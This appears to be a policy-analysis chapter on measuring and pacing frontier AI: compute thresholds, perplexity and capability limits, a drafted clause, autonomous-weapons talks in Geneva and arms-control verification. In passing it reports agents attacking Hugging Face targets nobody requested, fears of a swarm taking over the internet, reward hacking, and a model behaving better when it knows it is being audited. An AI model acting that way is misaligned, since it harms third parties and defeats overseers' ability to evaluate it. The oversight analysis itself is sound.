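Compute is the easiest of the five to define and to predict. A developer can estimate it before training starts by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days, which is hard to hide. A run of 10^25 operations would need about 2,900 chips for the same period.

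*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than this threshold, and some with far fewer. The figure covers later training stages as well as pretraining.

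A duty that applies only above 10^26 operations therefore misses some of the most capable models in the world, while a less efficient developer could exceed the threshold with a weaker model. For example, McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, outside the rules, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The laws may still cover Anthropic's largest models. Anthropic said that "most" of this year's Claude models were below the threshold, which Vladimir Nesov pointed out is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models being above it, in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

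Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient, which counts in favour of the disclosure's honesty. But a lower threshold only helps temporarily. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, because better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger runs. On international agreements, backslashN concluded that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models.

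Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned of a related problem almost two years earlier. Governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the way to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to models that use more computing power to reason about each question. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and later training all consume it, but the link between the size of one training run and the resulting model's capability has weakened.

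### The pacing debate

The current search for a better unit began in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing down by "pacing" rather than halting. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. One reason he gave was that AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

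The essay sets out three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, a step to which Amodei committed Anthropic at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

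A limit on the rate of progress needs a way to measure it. The German trade site KIberblick noted in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) that the obvious question of how to measure progress had gone unanswered since September. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure and published OpenAI's own figures, which companies normally keep secret.

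A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, the loss is the average of −ln p over a test text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI measures loss on some of its internal code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. An unreleased model from November 2026 had a loss of 0.732, or a perplexity of 2.1, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

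Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. According to 机器之心's summary of the case for perplexity, this single number reflects a broad range of abilities and does not max out the way ordinary tests do. Developers can also use it as a warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and can measure it before the riskier later stages of training begin.

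Two days later METR, the independent evaluator, published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The difference affects where to set a limit. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Pachocki expects the next group of new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get there from 0.732 in two and a half to four months at the recent rate, compared with about one and a half to two and a half years at the old rate.

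That extrapolation should be treated with caution because it rests on 13 models from one company. In a comment on the METR analysis, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered a more mundane explanation for the break: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part is a one-off catch-up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact. The blogger doubts this but raises a related concern, that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model's loss per token can rise even when the model is no worse. Measuring loss per character would remove that problem.

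#### What a limit on loss would miss

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied on 2 December with *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). It considers a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. The first objection is that companies could game the rule. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives probability zero to every token containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but a developer could try a subtler one. If its model gave 1% of the tokens a probability of one in a million and predicted the rest as well as before, this would add about 0.13 to a loss of 0.73 and hide about ten months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate.

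A company can also change the measurement without meaning to cheat, for example by training a model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming in such cases. Competent auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had obscured.

Their other main objection is what they call overhang. If companies may keep inventing better pretraining methods but may not use them, unused progress accumulates. Someone could steal it, or a company that left the agreement could apply it all at once. This is a new form of the breakout problem from Gan's model, and it gets worse with every month of compliance. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms as well. They also think it plausible that later training alone could turn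 an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

Even so, they favour the proposal. They think the difficulty of comparing companies is minor, because a third party could fairly easily build one test text for all of them. They expect other people to notice the most blatant gaming, and think companies could amend a flawed standard once it existed. But they support the proposal only if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and Pachocki does not name one in the essay.

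Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The figures also show that the companies' loss scales are not comparable. Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's code, while OpenAI's best model of November 2026 has a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's code, though nobody thinks the 2023 model is better.

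One drawback is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. 机器之心 gives the figures from Kaplan's charts, with capability measured on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
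| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet have the same loss, 0.279, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. SALT's launcher count had a similar defect, because a silo looked the same from above whether its missile carried one warhead or ten.

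Another drawback, in Kaplan's view, is that a worse loss barely hurts a company, because customers don't choose products by their loss. A developer could change how training winds down, or use an objective other than predicting the next token, and end up with a worse loss but an equally good product.

The last one is the most contested. Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, he compares four Claude models that went through the same later training. Anthropic's automated audit found less misbehaviour in the larger pretrained models, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 3.10, 2.79 and then 2.67 for the largest. This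 is thin support, because there are only four models and the largest was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the audit. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

OpenAI, by contrast, worries about lower loss because it lets models do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects the monitoring models to improve too. The two companies therefore disagree about whether a stronger pretrained model or more intense reinforcement learning is more dangerous, and neither has the data to settle it. Part of the dispute is narrower than it looks, because Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" and had listed advances outside pretraining among his own caveats.

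Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also takes up Amodei's idea of a cooling-off period, in which a company waits some days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Both proposals come from companies that the limits would bind, which is a reason to look closely at whose models a limit in each unit would stop first.

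### Capability scores

Test scores come closer than compute or loss to measuring what people worry about. The index in Kaplan's charts adapts the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. The public version gives slightly different numbers. In the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the first release of GPT-4o scores 128.3 (uncertainty range 117.9 to 130.6) and o3 scores 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9). The ranges do not overlap, so the point about loss also holds on an index that Anthropic does not run.

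The wide ranges make a rule hard to apply. Differences of three or four points between leading models often fall within the uncertainty, so a company just over a limit could truthfully say that it might be under. Comparisons also depend on test conditions. Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so its chart is not a fair ranking of the two companies.

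The choice of tests can change whether AI progress appears to be accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of progress and finds an acceleration in three. The fourth, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, shows a steady trend, possibly because companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks of that kind. If so, a rule based on the other three measures would encourage companies to train for whatever the tests left out. Tests also become less useful over time. The full title of METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

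Kaplan prefers capability scores to loss partly because they are hard to game. A company that wants a low score must either weaken the product it sells or lie about it, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie. This argument is convincing for released models but less so for models that a company uses only internally, which have no customers to disappoint and are often the strongest. Anthropic's best unreleased model in November scored 186.3, against 179.4 for its best released one. Scores also arrive late, since nobody can test a model until the company has trained it.

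### Shares of computing power and of research

Another approach is to limit how a company uses its computers, regardless of what that use produces. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to cap the compute that companies spend on improving AI capabilities, which requires defining that work. They set three tests for a definition. Cutting the activities it covers must slow AI progress substantially, it must hold up when companies relabel their work to escape it, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to apply it.

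Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would pass all three. Westover and Sheffield reject this because they want companies to be able to spend the rest of their compute on safety and to give outsiders access to their models. Their definition therefore excludes some work, such as narrow safety research and narrow product development, but classifies doubtful cases as capabilities work. It also ignores activities that use little compute. Somebody would still have to decide whether training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, is safety work or product improvement.

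A cap set as a share of compute also allows more capabilities work as total compute grows. If a company may use at most half its compute on capabilities and its total doubles in a year, it can end the year with as much capabilities compute as it had before the cap. The Washington treaty avoided this by fixing tonnages as well as ratios. Companies could also shift compute back to capabilities at any time, which Larsen and colleagues count as another form of overhang.

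The share of AI research done by AI is the measure closest to Amodei's main fear, that systems improve their successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking it, alongside how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates compute. The share is hard to define because it depends on what is counted. AI might write nearly all the code while people choose every experiment, in which case counting lines of code would give a high share and counting decisions a low one. The Rupture Brief reports Pachocki's view that models already help researchers turn ideas into working results but do not yet drive a research programme, a distinction that a single percentage would obscure. A company could also evade a cap on the share by having employees approve the AI's decisions without reading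 them.

This makes the research share a poor limit, at least for now, but it is still worth publishing. Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if companies coordinate on pacing, so a baseline from before any agreement would help.

### Drafting a clause

To turn Asilomar principle 5, on corner-cutting, into a rule, a drafter first has to choose which kind of corner-cutting it covers. The draft below covers using a much more capable model for AI research before anyone outside the company has tested it. It builds on the cooling-off period that Kaplan discusses, and its numbers are illustrative.

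> A developer that has used more than 10^25 operations to train any one model, counting every stage of training, shall not use a new model for research to improve AI capabilities if the new model scores more than 5 points above the developer's highest-scoring reviewed model on the agreed index. This restriction ends 30 days after independent evaluators receive full access to the new model, which then counts as reviewed. It does not apply to safety testing, or to repairing a security flaw under active attack if the developer informs the evaluators within 24 hours. The developer shall keep its training records and internal-use logs for two years and give the evaluators access to them.

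The actor is now a company above a compute threshold, and the activity is one kind of internal use. The unit is points on an index, with a limit of 5 points and a waiting period of 30 days. The rule has two exceptions. The evidence is the evaluators' scores and the company's records, which someone would still have to audit. Compute is used only to decide which companies the rule covers, and it is still reasonably good for that purpose.

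The clause can be tested on Anthropic's unreleased models, which scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November on the company's own index. If evaluators had already reviewed the August model, the September model would have had to wait 30 days, because it scored 6 points higher and the limit is 5. The November model would not have had to wait, because it scored only 4.5 points higher than the September one. A limit of 4 would have delayed both. Because new models are compared with reviewed ones, a company could not avoid the wait through a series of small improvements. Without a review of the November model, any later model scoring above 186.8 would have to wait.

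Some of the remaining choices are technical. The index needs a fixed set of tests, a standard configuration for running them, and a rule that the central estimate counts despite its uncertainty. Evaluators could settle these much as naval architects settled what to include in a ship's weight, although even the fuel rule of 1922 favoured some navies over others.

The rest are political. A threshold of 10^26 would exempt developers that a threshold of 10^25 covers, and who gains depends partly on how efficient Anthropic is compared with its rivals. A thirty-day wait matters a lot if a leader's advantage lasts six months, and little if it lasts three years. The draft ends the wait whatever the evaluators find. Letting them extend it would make the rule far stronger, but would also give a private organisation, or whichever government appoints it, a veto over a company's research.

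The baseline would probably cause the hardest argument. The draft compares each developer with its own earlier models, so a company that is behind has to wait as it catches up, just as the leader did. If the clause instead used the best model that any company has had reviewed, followers could catch up without waiting and only the leader would slow down. The naval powers faced this question in 1922 and answered it with a ratio that preserved the existing order. Japan accepted the lower number, later demanded equality, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

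The draft has no exception for national security, and a defence ministry that relies on these models would almost certainly ask for one. If it were granted, the rule would still apply to competition between companies but not to much of the competition between states.

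## Getting states to agree: autonomous weapons and frontier AI

A rule against racing does not bind a government that refuses to accept it, and the governments with the most to give up are often the ones that refuse. The longest-running test of this in AI is over autonomous weapons, the subject of Asilomar principle 18. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. Each of its five protocols covers one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers, and the newest dates from 2003.

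### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. They set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, after three such meetings, and endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (the law on how armies may fight) applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should consider the risk that terrorists acquire them. None of the principles forbids a weapon or mentions an arms race.

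The choice of forum helps explain why talks on autonomous weapons leave out the arms race. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) exists to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules govern whether an army can use a weapon lawfully, so two countries could build lawful autonomous weapons as fast as they could without breaking them. A ban on a category of weapon would stop competition in that category, but only as a side effect.

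The parties disagreed most deeply over whether to adopt a binding treaty, and the group's last mandate left that question open. As Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts, the parties told the experts in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", meaning its legal status. States that wanted a treaty and states that rejected one could both accept this wording, and the experts then spent three years on the content of a document that might not be binding.

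The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put forward a draft at the second session of 2024 and kept revising it until the last session. Support for using it as the basis for negotiations grew from 42 states in September 2025 to 76 a year later. The 76 included 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of the treaty's members, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

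### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Much of the argument was over the definition. An early version covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target without human intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a dispute in 2025 over whether to add "identify". Adding the word narrows the definition to weapons that perform all three functions by themselves, which excludes a system that leaves identification to a person. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) shows that "identify" was in the draft by December 2025, and it stayed in the report that the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026.

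That report defines an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari illustrates the possible effect of this change with a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the station, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording, but it might be under the new one. In a network of sensors and launchers, the component that spots the target may also differ from one attack to the next, so it is not always possible to say in advance what the weapon consists of. In den Bosch maintained that the two versions mean the same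 thing.

Before the adoption, he also put several understandings on record, which appear in a United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It also distinguishes a specific group of targets that soldiers have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation, from a class of targets from which the machine chooses. Sending drones against one tank column might therefore fall outside the definition, while sending them against any tank in a valley would fall inside it. The drones and their software could be identical, so an investigator who recovered the wreckage would still need to know what order the commander gave.

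Turkey joined the consensus but stated that every "must" in the text only reflected duties a state already had, and that the references to human control set no new standard. On this reading, the text adds no duties that a state could breach. Turkey also said that the work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states not to weaken the definition or the draft prohibitions (ICRC 2026). Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted in the final session on changes to widely supported provisions. The adopted version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. It also refers only to humanitarian law, whereas the draft referred to international law as a whole.

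The loss of "design and development" matters most for a norm against racing, because that is the stage at which competitors race. Dropping traceability makes it harder to establish after an attack whether a person or a machine chose the target. The text still says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it still restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, considered the text a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

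### Russia, the United States and the majority

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference was to decide the next step. It opened on 16 November 2026 and overran its planned five days into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with the draft due in 2028. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Britain, Germany and France suggested negotiating a text and leaving its legal status open, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

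The United States argued that international law already provides a framework for war, so guidelines are enough. Russia made the same argument and went further at a preparatory meeting in September, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The Russian delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions, thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and wanted each state to decide for itself what form human control should take. The majority replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria warned that without common rules, each country would interpret existing law in its own way.

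Both camps agree that humanitarian law applies, but they disagree about whether it already settles how much a human must decide. The majority says it does not, and has the better argument. If existing law gave a clear answer, Russia would not need to leave the form of control to each state, and Turkey would not need to record its own reading. Neither Russia nor the United States based its public case on a fear that others would cheat, so better inspections alone would not have changed their position.

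On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly to urge the CCW to begin negotiations. Five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Nine abstained. But the General Assembly cannot instruct the CCW, which by long practice decides only by consensus, meaning that no party objects.

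### The last night

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day of the conference. A diplomat had told Reuters beforehand that Russia planned to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking. Even so, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. Løvold (2026) described what happened to the proposal next in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

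| Time | Wording under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | The starting point |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Square brackets, the sign of disputed text, surround every operative part |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
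| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption | Binding status becomes one possibility among several |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The text no longer mentions binding force |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" are gone |

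Russia reportedly objected to both phrases that were removed in the last step, and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The only detailed account of the closed meeting comes from Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, so the sequence of events may have been less orderly than described here, although the result is not in doubt. Jurist also reports that the expert group will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

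The change of verb probably weakened the text less than the other deletions did. UN bodies have used "elaborate" for treaty drafting before. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention five years later. But that committee's mandate specified a convention as the result, while the Geneva mandate mentions neither a treaty nor a prohibition. The year 2028, previously the deadline for a draft protocol, is now when the group's mandate runs out.

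Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". It is a small step beyond the 2023 mandate, because the group now has to draft an instrument and not just its elements. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Outsiders can check whether diplomats meet and produce a document, but the commitment does not require any army to do anything differently.

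### How consensus shapes a text

Under a consensus rule, each party compares the proposed text with no text. A government content with the present situation loses little if the talks fail, so it can reject everything except what it would have accepted anyway. If 127 parties want a strict ban and one will tolerate only guidelines, the strongest text available is one that the last party slightly prefers to an embarrassing failure, however many others support a ban. Downs and colleagues' warning about shallow treaties applies especially here, because the consensus rule itself favors them.

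The rule also affects drafting. When drafters cannot agree on a duty, they choose a word that each side can read in its own way, such as "instrument", or qualify the duty with "where appropriate". States then put some of the meaning into statements for the record, as Turkey did. The text becomes less precise even when nobody intends to weaken it. States can also block procedure as well as substance. The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

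A serious argument for consensus is that it keeps the main military powers in the negotiations. Britain and China both praised the CCW in September for what it had achieved by consensus, and a rule on autonomous weapons that excluded the countries building most of them would leave much of the danger unaddressed. The veto can also protect a strict rule. In 2011 the United States supported a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states refused, mainly because they had already accepted a complete ban elsewhere and feared that a weaker text would legitimise the newer weapons.

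Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties (65 of 128) can call a conference on a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had already counted 66 parties in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. But parties that are ready to negotiate may not be ready to force a conference on Washington and Moscow. Article 8 also says that states must adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as" the convention, which they adopted by consensus, so a state could still veto the protocol at the end.

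Russia told the September meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in any other forum would be counterproductive. This preference makes sense for a government that wants no new rules, because its veto is useful only if the talks stay in the forum where it has one. The majority therefore has some leverage if it can credibly threaten to move the talks elsewhere.

### Treaties without the major powers

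States have carried out that threat twice. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to come back to Ottawa and sign a ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated the ban in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, did not get them, and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, which forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines.

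States took the same route to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. After parties to the CCW failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, Norway started a separate process, and states adopted the ban in Dublin in May 2008. More than 100 states have joined it.

China, Russia and the United States belong to neither treaty, but the members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled landmines and nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions. There are signs that the treaties have influenced non-members too. In the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, American forces are known to have used antipersonnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It is unclear how much the treaty contributed to this, because the United States had already stopped exporting the mines in 1992. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, ended production in 2016, partly blaming a political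 climate that had made export approvals hard to get.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed the limits of that influence. Russia has used both weapons there extensively. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice the same year that they would leave the landmine treaty, and all five were out by the end of February 2026. All five border Russia and cited the threat to their security.

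When Finland joined in 2012, it agreed to hold back while its rival did not, the worst outcome for a player in the prisoner's dilemma, but war with Russia seemed remote at the time. Once war looked more likely, holding back became riskier, and the treaty offered nothing in return because it had never bound Russia. The five countries left openly, giving six months' notice as the treaty allows. The rule was clear and governments took it seriously, but they kept it only while the risk seemed low.

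The treaty already addressed part of this problem by barring a member at war from leaving until the war ends. Ukraine could not withdraw, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty, a step the text does not provide for. Barring a country from withdrawing when it is most in danger may lead it to escape its obligations by other means.

A treaty among willing states would be harder to sustain for autonomous weapons than for landmines. Rich armies could manage without antipersonnel mines in the 1990s, whereas Ukraine and Russia both rely heavily on drones and are adding autonomy to them. The countries that have just left the landmine treaty would be unlikely to give up a newer weapon while Russia kept it. A treaty among willing states could still set a definition without opponents vetoing it, discourage suppliers and give later negotiators something to build on. It could not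 stop the arms race between the leading powers unless they eventually joined.

### Frontier AI: calls without a treaty

States that don't sign are an even larger problem for frontier models, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and by the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Norway, Finland, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore among those countries. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

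The Call for Control asks AI companies to adopt transparent safety measures, including mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "consider" a new international body, which would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

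This is the most specific plan for delegation that any large group of governments has endorsed for frontier AI, but it leaves out details such a body would need to work: what the thresholds measure, whether inspectors could enter a company, and what happens to a developer that fails. Because the commitment is only to "consider" the body, a government could also do so, reject it, and still have kept its word. The demand for testing is easier to check because each signatory's law either requires testing or does not. Such laws could also have effects abroad, since American companies that want to sell in Europe and Canada would have to meet the legal requirements there whether or not the United States had signed.

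Seven weeks later France and Britain did sign the Paris Call, which has no verification body and contains only a qualified commitment to outside testing. They may have signed for reasons unrelated to the difference in wording, but the pattern resembles Geneva, where getting more states to agree required softer language.

The two governments that matter most have said less in writing. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's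 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement.

The missing text matters because without it neither side can be held to anything. "Involved" could mean a person who chooses each target or one who switched the system on that morning. Joe Biden and Xi had done better in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts, but the agreement had no means of verification. The expert group's report of September 2026, despite its deletions, contains more about human control than anything published after Shenzhen, and both countries had accepted it.

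A more modest step may prove more useful. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after an earlier summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each government can at least tell whether the other attends the talks and answers messages, but outsiders will know only what the two choose to reveal.

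On 23 November, two days after the Geneva conference ended, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). No government has promised to meet this deadline, so missing it would not breach a commitment, but anyone can check in November 2027 whether a framework exists. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press for the framework. In 2023 Guterres also asked states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but they ended 2026 with a mandate to keep drafting until 2028.

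## How arms control treaties check compliance

A government that has agreed to a clear limit will want to know whether its rivals are keeping to it. Arms control treaties check this through a fairly standard sequence of steps. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, used most of them. From 2018 until it expired in February 2026, it allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

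### The verification cycle

Verification starts with a declaration. Under New START, each side gave the other a database of its missiles, bombers and launchers, with their types and locations. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, they exchanged this data twice a year. They also notified each other when weapons moved, and every missile had a unique identifier, so inspectors could compare what they found with the list. A declaration also makes small lies risky, because one unlisted missile at a base is evidence of a breach even if the total number of missiles is within the treaty's limit.

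States monitor each other from outside with satellites and other tools of their own, which the treaties call national technical means. Photographing missile bases by satellite is a form of spying, so the parties have to promise not to interfere with it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 33 arms control treaties and found ten such promises, all in treaties between two parties. Satellites are more useful when states also have to notify each other of missile movements. As the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so the Americans knew when to look.

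Satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile, so New START also had routine inspections. Each country could carry out 18 a year at short notice. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the number stayed visible. The other eight were at sites that held only non-deployed weapons.

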